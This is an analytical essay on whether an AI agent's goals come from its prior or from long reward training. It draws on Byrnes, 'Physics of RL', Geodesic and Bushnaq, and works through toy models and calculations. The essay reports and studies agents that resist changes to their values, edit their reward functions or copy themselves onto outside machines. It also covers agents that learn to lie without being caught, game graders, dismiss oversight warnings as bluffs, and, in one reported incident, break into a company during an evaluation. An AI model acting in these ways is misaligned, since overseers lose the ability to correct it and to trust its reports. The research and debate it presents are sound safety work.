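With continual learning, developers don't have to step in after every mistake, but something still has to compute the rewards while the agent works. A brain does this automatically. If an AI's rewards come from human ratings, people have to keep rating its behaviour, and they can only correct mistakes they recognise.

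The commenter who worried about the many goals compatible with a reward function said he was not assuming that training would end either. He expected a sufficiently coherent AI to prevent further changes to its values. Byrnes agreed that this was an important case, and it falls under the exceptions to his claim.

### Where correction fails

Byrnes makes two exceptions. The first is irreversible actions, such as an agent copying itself onto computers its developers don't control or editing its own reward function. A disappointing reward afterwards comes too late or never comes. The second is deliberate avoidance, where an agent stays away from situations because they would change what it wants, as people do with addictive drugs. From a developer's point of view, avoidance can be useful or harmful, depending on whether the goal it protects is good.

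These exceptions barely matter for a simple game-playing program, which can't edit its reward function and doesn't know that it will change with experience, but they matter a lot for the capable agents Byrnes writes about. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he argues that we should expect such agents to resist changes to their desires by default. He imagines offering a man who leads a long project to prevent nuclear war a drug that would leave him blissfully at peace with the world as it is. The man refuses because he would stop working on the project if he took it. The same reasoning applies to nearly any goal about the distant future.

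An AI would also have more ways than a person to protect its goals. It might be able to lower its own learning rate, build a successor that learns differently, or inspect each update and undo any that would change its goals. People can't edit their brains as easily as an AI could edit its code, so human experience probably makes correction by reward look more dependable than it would be for an AI.

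Byrnes describes resistance to goal change as a very strong default, but not a certainty. People often welcome changes in their desires over the decades and think of themselves as older and wiser. An agent might also want to protect its goals but be unable to.

A simple calculation shows why the exceptions matter even if they are rare. Suppose an agent with a mistaken goal tries one new plan after another. Each plan has a probability c of bringing a disappointment that corrects the goal, and a probability p of locking the goal in before that can happen. The probability that the goal gets locked in first is

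p / (p + c)

If c is 20% and p is 1%, the mistaken goal survives about 5% of the time. Sample efficiency raises c, because the agent learns more from each lower-than-expected reward. But an agent that learns quickly will probably also figure out quickly how its training works, which raises p. If p is also 20%, the mistaken goal survives half the time. These probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for future agents. But if both rise together, efficiency alone doesn't make the mistaken goal more likely to be corrected.

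Byrnes concedes that the goals an agent would lock in depend on which desires it acquires earlier and which later. He says this order may depend on the agent's inductive biases, its training environment and perhaps even the random seed, the arbitrary number that sets the starting point of training. The argument from priors predicts this dependence, but Byrnes calls it a minor problem, partly because it still seems possible to make some guesses about the outcome. It is minor compared with others on his list.

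In another discussion, Byrnes describes how this might happen. Suppose that in an agent's first few tasks, completing the task and receiving reward nearly always go together. The agent might come to want task completion, reward, or both, and he finds it hard to predict which. If it wants task completion and already understands its situation well, it may deliberately avoid cases where only one of the two occurs, because those cases would change its goal. It could then keep a goal that more experience would have removed. Byrnes is glad that an agent could avoid becoming fixated on reward this way, but very unhappy that it could lock in its values before they match what its developers want.

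### Rewards that respond to thoughts

Self-correction also requires that pursuing the mistaken goal eventually leads to a disappointing reward. The commenter thought Byrnes was imagining only "slightly new cases", and that the disappointing reward might never come on questions such as which minds matter in a distant future.

Byrnes's reply, that innate social rewards can respond to thoughts, depends on a hypothesis about how the brain works. He explains it in *Reward Function Design* (2025) using the example of a spider. Evolution could build a detector for a large spider in a person's field of view, but not for having good reason to believe a spider is nearby. If only the sight of the spider were punishing, a person could end the punishment by closing their eyes.

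Byrnes suggests that the brain trains a predictor on cases its innate detector can recognise. The predictor then responds to similar thoughts, and that response itself produces a negative reward. The person therefore feels bad about a spider they cannot see, and continues to avoid it.

He thinks compassion works in a similar way. In a thought experiment, a supernatural being offers his spouse a small bubble tea if he presses a button that would vaporise a distant planet of billions of peaceful aliens. Nobody on Earth would ever find out. He would refuse because just thinking about the aliens' suffering is unpleasant. An AI whose rewards depended only on visible consequences would lose no reward by pressing the button.

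Harming people who are far away often brings no visible penalty, so we might expect a learner to lose this kind of compassion over time. Byrnes proposes that this doesn't happen because the brain updates its detector for other people only when it has direct evidence of a person, such as a face or a voice. The rest of the time the learning rate is zero, but the detector still responds to thoughts about people. He says this explanation is oversimplified and incomplete.

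If he is right, rewards can shape an agent's goals for distant futures in some ways that rewards for visible outcomes could not. But those goals would still depend on the prior, because the detector learns from human faces and voices and must generalise to other cases. Several detectors could fit all the same faces and voices yet respond differently to a gurgling alien or a computer program.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes lists getting the wrong "moral circle" as a way his approach could fail. The AI might care as little about people as most people care about bacteria, or it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. People with similar innate drives also disagree about what to care about. Some care about the feelings of flies, and a person who saw bees as automatons may start caring about them after reading a blog post or because their friends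 do.

A commenter under *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* argued that much of people's moral concern comes from culture. For most of history, almost nobody objected to slavery, even among people who saw slaves suffer every day. Reasoning and social pressures towards cooperation later produced ideas such as utilitarianism, which some people absorbed so thoroughly that they now feel them viscerally. If this is right, learners with the same innate rewards can end up with very different moral circles, depending largely on what they absorb from other people. A language model would absorb much of this during pretraining.

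### Lying and getting caught

Where rewards do arrive, they correct the agent towards whatever the reward function rewards, which may not be what its designers wanted. Byrnes illustrates this by comparing two rules:

- negative reward for lying
- negative reward for getting caught lying

The two rules are the same in practice, even though the first sounds good and the second bad, because the reward function can only penalise lies that someone detects.

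Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on an agent's visible behaviour and the state of the world. He says almost every reward function in the research literature is of this type. He expects that training with any behaviorist reward function would eventually lead a capable agent to pretend to cooperate while it looks for opportunities to do what it wants.

Continued learning makes this problem worse. Suppose an agent believes that every lie reduces its reward, but its overseers catch only nine lies in ten. When a lie succeeds, the agent gets more reward than it expected. The learning algorithm updates the value function just as it did after the empty corner, but this time the update moves the agent away from honesty and towards lying carefully. A more sample-efficient agent would need fewer successful lies to learn to lie carefully.

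Byrnes is fairly sure that an agent would learn to avoid getting caught before it learned not to mislead. If so, developers could not get an honest agent by stopping the updates early. He doubts that honesty is the simpler idea, since both require the agent to model what another person believes, and getting caught has a more immediate effect because the other person gets annoyed. He offers no experiment to support this. His claim is also about agents that learn their desires from reward, and it might not hold for a model that learned a great deal about honesty from text before it received any rewards.

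Byrnes wants reward functions that respond to what the agent is thinking as well as to what it does. Such a function might read signals from inside the agent's planning system, which he believes the brain does in a rudimentary way. He thinks such rewards are necessary but not sufficient for safe agents of this type. Rewards for satisfying curiosity also depend on the agent's internal state, but he thinks they make the problem worse.

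His main model is a pair of human drives. Sympathy Reward is the pleasure people get from believing a friend is happy, and the displeasure they get from believing a friend is suffering. Approval Reward comes from believing that someone they like or admire thinks well of them. Even imagining such approval is slightly rewarding, and he thinks this is how people come to take pride in being honest or kind. He wants a powerful AI to have both drives because one with only Sympathy Reward might put everyone on a heroin drip to maximise their pleasure.

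Even so, Byrnes was long unsure whether this kind of honesty depends on a chance of getting caught. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence might find lies that nobody could detect, and imagining being caught would not stop it from telling them. But he worries about being caught even in lies that the other person wouldn't much mind, and he is hardly bothered when he annoys people by disagreeing with them, if he is confident he is right. He takes this to suggest that pride in being honest matters more than fear of exposure. He concludes that motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only under conditions that do not arise automatically.

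### Why nobody has a good reward function

Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that would make a powerful agent of this type care about people. One difficulty, which he raises in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), is that developers write reward functions in code, not natural language. They have to turn "improve my fitness" into something a program can measure, such as the number of steps on a wearable tracker. An AI could then raise the number by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker.

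Silver proposes including human feedback, so that the AI changes course when it causes distress. Byrnes replies that the AI could get a higher score by forcing people to give positive feedback. Silver and Sutton also suggest a reward function that adapts to its users over time. Byrnes thinks this would not help if every form the function could take leads to dangerous behaviour. He thinks a solution probably exists, because something in the human reward function makes compassion and following norms feel good in themselves, but he says few researchers are looking for it. He estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be and the rest on how to maximise it.

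Until someone finds a good reward function, continued learning is a risk because it fits the agent's desires more and more closely to the flaws in its current one. Developers could limit the updates, as the brain seems to do with compassion. But then early mistakes might never be corrected, and the agent would have to extend ideas such as "human flourishing" to new situations without reward to guide it. A person in an unfamiliar situation can keep thinking about it and notice how they feel, but Byrnes suspects that an AI without similar instincts might form its preference almost at random.

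He does not resolve this dilemma. The dilemma weakens the case for relying on self-correction, because developers with an imperfect reward function have good reason to restrict the updates that self-correction depends on. The more they restrict these updates, the more the agent's prior determines its goals.

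## The case that long and varied training overrides the prior

Developers of today's language models are making reinforcement learning longer and more varied, rather than limiting updates to preserve what a model learned early on. Some people expect this to override most of what the prior favoured. They think the argument from priors rests on a false premise, that an agent settles on its goals after a handful of rewards. Frontier systems receive huge numbers of rewards, so whichever way of thinking earns the most should eventually prevail.

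*What goals will AIs have?* applies this reasoning to the pursuit of reward. Suppose an agent aims at something else, such as obeying its written specification. If obeying ever reduces its reward during training, the training will shift it a little towards caring about reward, because an agent that understands how its training works gets the most reward by trying to get it.

This only works if there is enough training, and if the training includes situations in which the agent's other aims cost it reward.

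### The scale of current reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning used to be a small last step in building a language model. Its size now varies a lot between companies. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reports in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that its reinforcement learning budget exceeds 10% of the cost of pretraining. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pretrained model, and that training after pretraining used more computing power than pretraining had.

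Others spent much less. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), by two industry analysts, puts the figure at around 5% of pretraining compute for Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, and probably below 5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch. It also reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one pretrained model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of gains came from later training. That is good evidence that reinforcement learning can add a lot of ability, but it doesn't show how much the models' goals changed.

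The tasks have become more varied too. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies that sell training environments, such as working copies of delivery websites, which cost about $20,000 each. OpenAI has bought hundreds of these sites. Other environments imitate email, office chat, accounting and chip design. For coding alone, DeepSeek used 24,667 tasks extracted from GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

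However, using a lot of computing power does not necessarily produce a lot of reward signals. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that a pass-or-fail task that takes a model more than a million tokens to attempt provides less than one bit of information per million tokens. He estimates that reinforcement learning now yields roughly a millionth as much information per unit of computation as pretraining, and expects the ratio to worsen as tasks get longer.

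Growth in reinforcement learning may slow as well. Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that companies could increase this training so quickly only because they started from a very low base. He calculates that a model needs 10,000 times as much of this training to gain as much as it would from using 100 times as much computation on its answers. Epoch AI cautions in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* that the data behind such estimates are thin and that the training has probably become more efficient since.

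Even so, the totals are large compared with the 20 bits needed to single out one goal in a million. If a model makes 100 attempts at each of DeepSeek's 24,667 coding tasks and gets half a bit from each attempt, it gets about 1.2 million bits in total. But nearly all of those bits are about how to write working code, and agents with quite different motives could pass the same tests.

### A model of how reward-seeking spreads

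*Physics of RL*, a 2026 online essay, uses a toy model to work out when training should favour reward-seeking. It sorts attempts at a task into reward-seeking ones and all others, in which the AI uses what it has learned about the task without thinking about reward. The expected reward is

J = pS + (1 − p)L

where p is the probability that an attempt is reward-seeking, S is the average reward for reward-seeking attempts (the reward-seeking skill) and L is the average for the others (the local skill).

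For example, an AI might write programs that have to pass a set of tests. It earns an average reward of 0.5 when it just programs, and 0.7 when it first works out what the tests check. If it seeks reward this way in one of every hundred attempts, its expected reward is 0.01 × 0.7 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.502. The skill gap, S − L, is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. As long as the gap is positive, training makes reward-seeking attempts more common.

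The skills themselves also improve with practice, and a skill's learnability is how much it improves for a given amount of practice. While reward-seeking is rare, the local skill gets nearly all the practice and may catch up. Once it has, reward-seeking attempts earn no more reward than the others, so training stops favouring them. In a single environment, reward-seeking can therefore win either by starting with a lead that the local skill is too slow to close, or by starting level and improving fast enough to pull ahead.

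When an agent trains in several environments, transfer also matters, meaning how much learning in one environment carries over to another. A trick for laying out spreadsheets is little use for repairing a database, but a habit of asking how the grader works might help with both. The skill that transfers best gains the most from the added environments. When the environments are all alike, adding more of them has the same effect as raising the learnabilities in a single environment.

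The essay's main result is that the lower the starting p, the more environments it takes for reward-seeking to dominate at the end of training. The relation is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold cut in p multiplies the required number of environments by about the same factor.

The same pattern appeared in simulations with up to 10,000 environments that differed at random. These simulations assumed that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills. The distances between environments were also rescaled to make the cases comparable, so only the slopes of the lines are meaningful, not the number of environments.

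If the assumptions hold, varied training can make even a very unlikely way of thinking dominant. But the prior determines how much variety that takes, so the AI's initial habits and the variety of its training both still matter.

### How much a low starting probability matters

A simpler calculation, not taken from *Physics of RL*, shows how long a low prior can delay reward-seeking. Hold both skills fixed, so that the gap S − L stays at g. Let p depend on an adjustable score z through the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which makes z the logarithm of the odds of a reward-seeking attempt. Plain policy gradient with step size α changes z in proportion to its effect on expected reward:

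dz/dt = α × dJ/dz = αg p(1 − p)

A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so

dp/dt = αg p²(1 − p)²

When p is small, the habit of seeking reward grows slowly for two reasons. The AI rarely makes a reward-seeking attempt, so it rarely receives the reward for one. And when it does, the resulting increase in the log odds adds very little to p, because p is close to zero.

Integrating from a starting probability p₀ gives the time until half of all attempts are reward-seeking:

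T = [1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)] / (αg)

The table compares this with an ideal Bayesian whose rewards each favour the habit 3 to 1, as in the maze with the misfiring equipment.

| Starting probability | Policy gradient: time to reach 50%, in units of 1/(αg) | Ideal Bayesian: rewards to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 | 2.0 |
| 0.01 | 108 | 4.2 |
| 0.001 | 1,013 | 6.3 |
| 0.0001 | 10,017 | 8.4 |

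Each tenfold cut in the starting probability p₀ makes policy gradient take nearly ten times as long, while the Bayesian needs only about two more rewards. The columns use different units, so only their growth is comparable. The number of rewards the Bayesian needs grows with the logarithm of 1/p₀, while policy gradient's training time grows almost in proportion to 1/p₀.

Plain policy gradient complicates the argument from priors because it needs a lot of data, yet a low prior delays it far more than it delays the ideal learner. Part of that delay comes from the algorithm rather than a shortage of evidence. Natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales the updates, would raise the log odds at a steady rate αg, so it would reach p = 0.5 in 4.6/(αg) updates from p = 0.01 and 6.9/(αg) from p = 0.001. These figures assume average updates, but any method that learns only from its own attempts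 must still wait for the first reward-seeking one, which takes about 1,000 attempts on average at p = 0.001.

With a fixed gap, reward-seeking always dominates eventually. But if the local skill catches up, a delay can become permanent. Suppose α is 1 and the gap starts at 0.2 and shrinks by 0.1% per step. Over all of training, α times the gap adds up to 0.2/0.001 = 200. An AI that starts at p = 0.01 needs a total of 108 to reach the halfway point, so it ends up reward-seeking in about 99% of attempts. An AI that starts at p = 0.001 needs 1,013, so it stalls at about 0.12% of attempts. Both end up earning nearly the same reward, although they think about their tasks in very different ways.

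More varied training can reverse this. Suppose the AI trains in N such environments at once, and that each passes on a tenth of its push towards reward-seeking to every other, while the local skills don't transfer. The total push is then 1 + 0.1(N − 1) times as large. If reward-seeking starts at 0.001, it passes the halfway point with at least 42 environments. If it starts at 0.0001, it needs at least 492. This is close to the straight line in *Physics of RL*.

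### Doubts about the model

*Physics of RL* warns against taking the details of its model seriously. Real attempts don't divide neatly into two kinds, and a single number can't capture everything that goes into reward-seeking. The model also adds up transfers in the simplest possible way and assumes that getting better at one skill never helps with the other. *Physics of RL* suggests that a more realistic model would let reward-seeking attempts benefit from local skills, which would make reward-seeking win more easily.

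The author also doesn't think that long training has to produce reward-seeking. An AI could in principle memorise a good action for every training situation and earn full reward without any concept of reward. Because existing training runs are too complicated for testing the model, the essay proposes small experiments in which researchers would set the skill gap and the starting probability themselves and measure the transfer.

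One commenter wanted the model to include how much training it takes to learn a skill. If one general skill of reward-seeking could replace thousands of local skills, it would take less training than learning them all, and it might come to dominate from almost any starting point. But reward-seeking might depend on local skills in every environment. For example, an AI that knows a grader rewards correct proofs still needs the mathematical skill to write one. In that case the AI would have to learn both, and training might just improve its mathematics.

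The same commenter noted that arithmetic also transfers well across environments, though it has nothing to do with reward-seeking. Varied training therefore favours general skills of all kinds, including many that developers want. Another commenter thought reward-seeking could help an AI find effective strategies, but that task-specific drives might make those strategies easier to notice and learn. The toy model can't resolve this because it takes learnabilities and transfers as inputs.

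A third commenter objected to the way the essay contrasts ordinary reinforcement learning with reasoning about reward. The commenter separated whether an AI plans ahead from whether it treats the grading process as fixed or as something it can tamper with, which gives four possible combinations. An AI that plans ahead to raise a fitness score might force its user to exercise if it treats the grading process as fixed, or seize control of the computer that stores the score if it treats the process as something it can tamper with. The author replied that the essay does not try to separate good behaviour from bad, and that a reward-seeker could behave terribly in unfamiliar situations, or perfectly well if it asked itself what a good grader would reward there.

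Even if training reliably produced reward-seekers, they would still need some idea of what counts as reward when nobody is grading them. Several such ideas would fit the training equally well, and the prior would favour some of them.

*What goals will AIs have?* adds that training has a finite number of steps, and that conflicts between reward and an agent's other aims may be too rare for the long-run trend to matter. In an older online debate, a critic imagined a StarCraft program that could earn a million points from a glitch by performing 300 exact actions in a row. Like MuZero with its king march, the program would never find the sequence by chance in a realistic amount of time. Modern language models might find such a glitch by reasoning about it, but their developers would have to give them the opportunity.

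Human behavior is also some evidence against this view. People receive rewards throughout their lives, in widely varied situations, yet most do not become obsessed with their own reinforcement. The closest exceptions the essay gives are people addicted to drugs and egoists who consciously put their own happiness first. However, people also avoid experiences that would change their desires, whereas most AI models cannot choose their training tasks.

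### Reward-seeking in trained models

Some models already reason about their rewards. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, documented this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). *Physics of RL*, whose author worked on that study, describes the reasoning as having emerged naturally.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* tracked this habit through part of the reinforcement learning meant to improve the capabilities of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The researchers built a very simple task in which a direct instruction conflicted with a hint about reward, and counted how often the model followed the hint by giving an odd number.

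As training went on, the model followed the hint more often. It also increasingly followed hints about a "score" or a "grade", but not hints about a "cost" or a "loss", so it probably wasn't just doing whatever the prompt drew attention to. By the end of the run, the model even decoded and followed a hint written in brainfuck, a programming language known for being almost unreadable.

Stronger instructions reduced this behaviour without eliminating it. The late version of the model sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt stated that doing so would be misaligned. Warning the model that people would review its reasoning didn't completely stop the behaviour either. In these cases the model often reasoned its way to the conclusion that the warning was a bluff.

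The researchers compared earlier and later versions from one run, so this is fairly direct evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen reward-seeking. But the evidence comes from only that run, and it doesn't test the main prediction of *Physics of RL* because the researchers didn't compare varied training with narrow training.

The released version of o3 followed the hint less often. In the comments on the post, one of the researchers said it was unclear how much safety training had removed the habit and how much it had only masked it. He was confident that some of the habit remained, and noted that the released model sometimes behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested.

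The model's goal is also unclear. The researcher argued that nobody could currently tell whether it valued reward for its own sake or sought reward to get through training with some other goal intact. Another participant thought that an AI protecting a hidden goal would not cheat so openly. The researcher replied that developers rarely respond to this kind of cheating with major retraining, so such an AI might see little risk in it.

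The AI's reason for seeking reward matters to the argument from priors. If the AI values reward itself, training may have replaced the goals its prior favoured. If it seeks reward to protect another goal, that goal could come straight from the prior, and every reward would help preserve it.

OpenAI reports that by the end of the run, the model's written reasoning in some scenarios had become so elaborate that researchers had difficulty telling whether the model believed it was in a safety test. A model could also recognise a safety test but wrongly conclude that following a dangerous instruction would earn reward.

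A better test would change what a model believes about reward and check whether its behaviour changes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) develops a measurement based on giving models contrasting beliefs. *What goals will AIs have?* suggests a similar check, in which developers reward something that plainly violates the specification and see whether the AI does it.

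An incident outside the laboratory's planned experiments also provides evidence. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a July 2026 evaluation seemed mainly to want to understand how the automated scorer worked. This finding does not establish that reward caused the motivation. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so an agent that simply wanted to pass would also have studied the scorer, and METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

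### Goals that training cannot separate

Long training can override a prior when one way of behaving earns more reward than another. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the AI safety research group Geodesic, gives an example in which an AI can solve 80% of its tasks honestly and all of them by cheating. If cheating starts out rare enough, the AI first learns to solve the tasks honestly. With enough further training, it switches to cheating, because cheating also earns reward on the remaining 20%.

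In this model, the average update always leads to the highest-reward behaviour eventually. Real training uses a limited number of attempts, so chance also matters. In Geodesic's simulations with small batches of attempts and large updates, runs from the same starting point ended with different behaviours, depending on what the AI happened to try first.

Longer training does not move an AI toward the way of thinking its developers want if another way of thinking earns the same reward. Geodesic compares an AI that does its work to help the user with one that does the same work to get a high score. Both motives lead to the same success rate in training, so training reinforces the more common motive more strongly, as it would the more common of two equally rewarded actions.

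Geodesic proved that if two behaviours tie for the highest reward and a worse one is also available, the behaviour that was more likely at the start keeps becoming more likely relative to the other. The proof covers the average training update in a simple model, and Geodesic stresses that language models may behave differently. In its simulations, AIs that started with different mixtures of two motives had identical success rates throughout training and behaved differently only in new situations, where the motives led to different actions.

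Because this is a gap in coverage, more tasks of the same kind cannot close it. In Geodesic's model, they would only increase the lead of whichever motive the AI started with more of.

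## The case that sample efficiency makes good values easier to teach, and the reply

If training strengthens whichever motive a model started with more of, it helps developers when that motive is the one they want. Sample efficiency might therefore make good values easier to teach. On this view, an efficient agent does take its goals largely from its prior, but a model pretrained on human writing has already learned what people value, so a few examples might be enough to make it act on that knowledge.

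### Selecting a concept the model already has

The argument appears in a 2026 online discussion of proposals for making AI safe. The person who started the discussion complained that many proposals depend on a step of "magic" generalisation. For example, developers reward a model for good behaviour in cases they can verify and hope it also behaves well in cases they can't. Someone then asked whether people have a special ingredient that lets them learn from little data and generalise well, and whether safety researchers should look for it.

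One participant argued that sample efficiency would help in teaching good values, even though language models seem to have learned about human values without it. To predict text, a model has to understand the people who write it, so after training on billions of tokens, which is very inefficient, it probably has a decent representation of what they care about. But this knowledge isn't connected to the model's actions in the right way. Later training has to connect them, and a more sample-efficient learner would need fewer examples for that. People could then spend more time checking each example for mistakes and making sure that it doesn't encourage the wrong thing.

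Ideally, the model would learn to tie its behaviour to its concept of human values. The participant thought current training tends to teach many special cases instead. They also suspected that a concept learned from billions of tokens is more fragile than one learned from less data, but conceded that many other things would have to go right.

Selecting a concept that a model already has could take far less information than teaching it a new one. In another discussion, commenters wondered how long a manual for alien zookeepers would have to be for most of the humans in their care to survive. One guessed a single textbook, and another somewhere between kilobytes and megabytes. A one-megabyte manual contains 8 million bits, far more than a handful of rewards can convey. But suppose a model has already learned the manual's contents from text, as one of a million concepts that could guide its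 behaviour. Singling out one concept in a million takes about 20 bits, so pretraining would have supplied nearly all of the information.

The selected concept might also apply to situations that nobody has demonstrated. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes's review of the debate over whether an AI's good behaviour will keep up with its abilities, summarises an argument for this that he credits to Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope. People generally find it much easier to know what they want than to work out how to get it. Byrnes doesn't know how to make a super-plague, for instance, but he is against making one. An AI that had learned people's preferences could therefore follow them on tasks well beyond people's own abilities, and could ask when it was unsure.

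A commenter elsewhere went further and described sample efficiency as another name for robust behaviour out of distribution. An efficient learner can grasp what its examples were meant to convey even when the gaps between them are wider, so it should also be able to go further beyond its training before it goes wrong. On this view, safety researchers need the same ability that the argument from priors treats as a danger. But a learner can be very good at finding a simple rule that fits its examples without finding the rule its teacher intended.

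### What careful checking can fix

Suppose developers want a model to be sincere, but it might learn to flatter people instead. In 99% of ordinary conversations, sincerity and flattery call for the same answer. In the other 1%, hurried reviewers prefer the flattering answer 60% of the time. With 1,000 hours of reviewing time, the developers can give 36 seconds each to 100,000 examples or ten hours each to 100. Suppose also that each example where the two goals differ multiplies the odds in favour of the rewarded goal by 9.

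| Examples | Number on which the goals differ | Reviewers reward sincerity | Reviewers reward flattery | Effect on the odds of sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000, reviewed quickly | 1,000 | 400 | 600 | divided by 9²⁰⁰ |
| 100 drawn at random, reviewed carefully | about 1 | about 1 | 0 | multiplied by about 9 |
| 100 chosen to include hard cases, reviewed carefully | 20 | 19 | 1 | multiplied by 9¹⁸ |

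The large set makes things worse because the reviewers' bias is systematic, so more examples add to it. The small, well-chosen set multiplies the odds of sincerity by more than 10¹⁷, enough to overcome almost any prior. The numbers are invented, and a real learner would not treat every example as independent evidence, but they show that the argument from better-checked examples can work.

Most of the improvement comes from choosing the examples. Even if developers carefully review 100 random examples, there is a 37% chance that none of them separates sincerity from flattery, and then the learner's prior determines which one it learns. Developers can include the hard cases on purpose only if they already suspect flattery. Efficiency also makes any missed error more harmful, since a learner that draws strong conclusions from each example will also draw them from a bad one.

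### A narrower search

Another reason for hope is that a learner's behavior may be easier to predict when something familiar guides its search. In a debate about reinforcement learning, one commenter argued that when rewards are rare, a learner will almost never find them without help, such as a good model of the world or hints along the way. If a strong language model guides the search, what that model already knows shapes the learner's options, and people can make much better guesses about what the learner will do. The commenter contrasted such practical methods with a computer fast enough to try every possible program and keep the one that earns the most reward. Nobody could guess what that program would do outside training.

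The commenter placed MuZero closer to the guided end of this range. It finds chess moves that surprise people, but the structure of the game keeps its training from producing a superintelligence that values paperclips.

Byrnes replied that a method can have enough structure to work and still leave its search free to find solutions its designers never imagined. Nobody could have predicted from the human brain's learning algorithm that a civilisation of humans would invent nuclear weapons. The commenter did not disagree, and said the question for any method is how much freedom its search has.

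This makes the hopeful view more plausible for an agent that starts from a language model than for one that learns everything from reward. It also gives the prior more influence. A search that stays close to a pretrained model's habits is predictable only to someone who knows those habits, and they may include behavior learned from the many villains in its training text.

### Why flawed training still teaches skill

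The most direct reply is *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (August 2026), a post by Lucius Bushnaq, who studies the inner workings of neural networks. It expands on a comment he made in the discussion about magic generalisation. He agrees that there is probably some ingredient for learning well from little data, but expects it to improve capabilities and not alignment, by which he means having the values that people would want an AI to have.

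He starts by observing that a training environment is never quite what its designers think. Some labels are wrong, the code has bugs, and the agent finds strategies that nobody considered. A model can still become more capable in such an environment, because general ability raises the score on almost any task. If developers meant to train a model on weather data and accidentally gave it the Spanish Wikipedia, it would be worse at weather than they had hoped but would still learn a great deal. Even a model that cheats on its tests may need persistence and ingenuity to avoid being caught.

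Mistakes do not improve values in this way. Bushnaq imagines an AI with something like human empathy, which spends a few of its reasoning steps wondering whether maths problems are the best use of its time, or whether its overseers think well of it. Over ten million calculus problems, it scores lower than an AI with a stranger goal and better concentration, even though the empathetic AI is the one its developers wanted.

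The problem affects careful reviewers too. An aligned AI probably wouldn't tell its graders everything they wanted to hear, and it might complain about some of the maths they gave it. Reviewers who were confident in the wrong standard of good behaviour would mark it down for this, even if they spent ten hours on each example.

How much this matters to an efficient agent depends on the size of the flaw. In the earlier comparison of policy gradient methods, natural policy gradient raised the log odds of a behaviour by αg per update, where g was the gap in reward. If α is 1 and empathy lowers the AI's reward by 0.0003 per attempt, the more focused goal, starting from odds of 1 to 1,000, would need about 23,000 updates to reach even odds. In 100 updates, its odds would rise by only 3%. An agent that needed little training would therefore be largely safe from pressures this small, which is a real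 advantage even if Bushnaq's argument is correct.

But if flattery earned 0.2 more reward than sincerity, it would catch up in about 35 updates. Short training helps with slight distortions that would build up over millions of attempts, but it protects much less against a large error in what people reward. The calculation also leaves out how much more an efficient agent might learn from each update.

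### The logarithm and the flatterer

Bushnaq's other argument is that a model can correct mistakes after training. Suppose that, by coincidence, nearly all the logarithm problems in a model's training data had answers beginning with 2. The model learned to calculate logarithms, but also to expect a 2 at the start. Later it uses a logarithm while designing a suspension bridge. The answer conflicts with other calculations, or the code that depends on it poorly predicts how the bridge behaves in a storm. The model looks for the error, finds it, and redoes the calculation without relying on its expectation about the first digit. It had a reason to fix the mistake without supervision, because the mistake interfered with what it was trying to do.

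Suppose the developers tried to teach a model to be nice, but their examples sometimes gave higher scores for flattering the reviewer. The model learned to value doing things that seem nice, and also making people psychologically dependent on it when it can. Like the model with the logarithms, it has learned a mixture of something its developers wanted and something they didn't. If it notices its desire to make people dependent, it may well form an opinion about it, but it will judge the desire by the values it already has. It might decide to give up flattery, give up being nice, or merge the two into a new trait. A wrong choice would not cause an obvious practical failure, such as a bridge collapsing.

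Eliezer Yudkowsky had made the same point earlier, and *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* quotes his phrase that "reality hits back" when a belief is wrong. People show a similar pattern. Evolution gave them a rush of adrenaline that helped against tigers but gets in the way during a maths test, and they try to compensate because they want to pass. Evolution also gave them a desire for sex, which led to children. People then invented condoms, and Bushnaq notes that they aren't particularly motivated to bring that desire back into line with reproduction. When people do change their drives, they choose which ones, as in Byrnes's example of people who take Ozempic because they dislike how hungry they are.

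The contrast is persuasive, but not quite as clean as the two examples suggest. A continuing reward signal can also change a value from outside, as in Byrnes's account of disappointment. More importantly, a value can refer to something in the world. If an AI wants to give people what they want, then a false belief about what they want is a factual error, much like a mistake about the first digit of a logarithm, and the AI can discover it by watching or asking. The commenters who discussed the alien zookeeper made this point when they said that a competent zookeeper who cared about the humans would find out more about their needs.

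Bushnaq says that a model could come to want the values its trainers wanted it to have, but that someone would first have to instil that desire cleanly enough for it to dominate the model's decisions. His main disagreement with the hopeful view seems to be over whether a few examples can do this. If they can, the model's ordinary competence may take care of many of the details. If they instil a slightly different desire, the model will use its competence to pursue that instead. An AI that wanted people to *report* being satisfied would also study them closely, and people who had become dependent on it might report being very satisfied.

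### Which concept the examples select

Sample efficiency therefore makes good values easier to teach only if the intended concept is the easiest one for the model to select and if selecting it changes what the model is trying to do.

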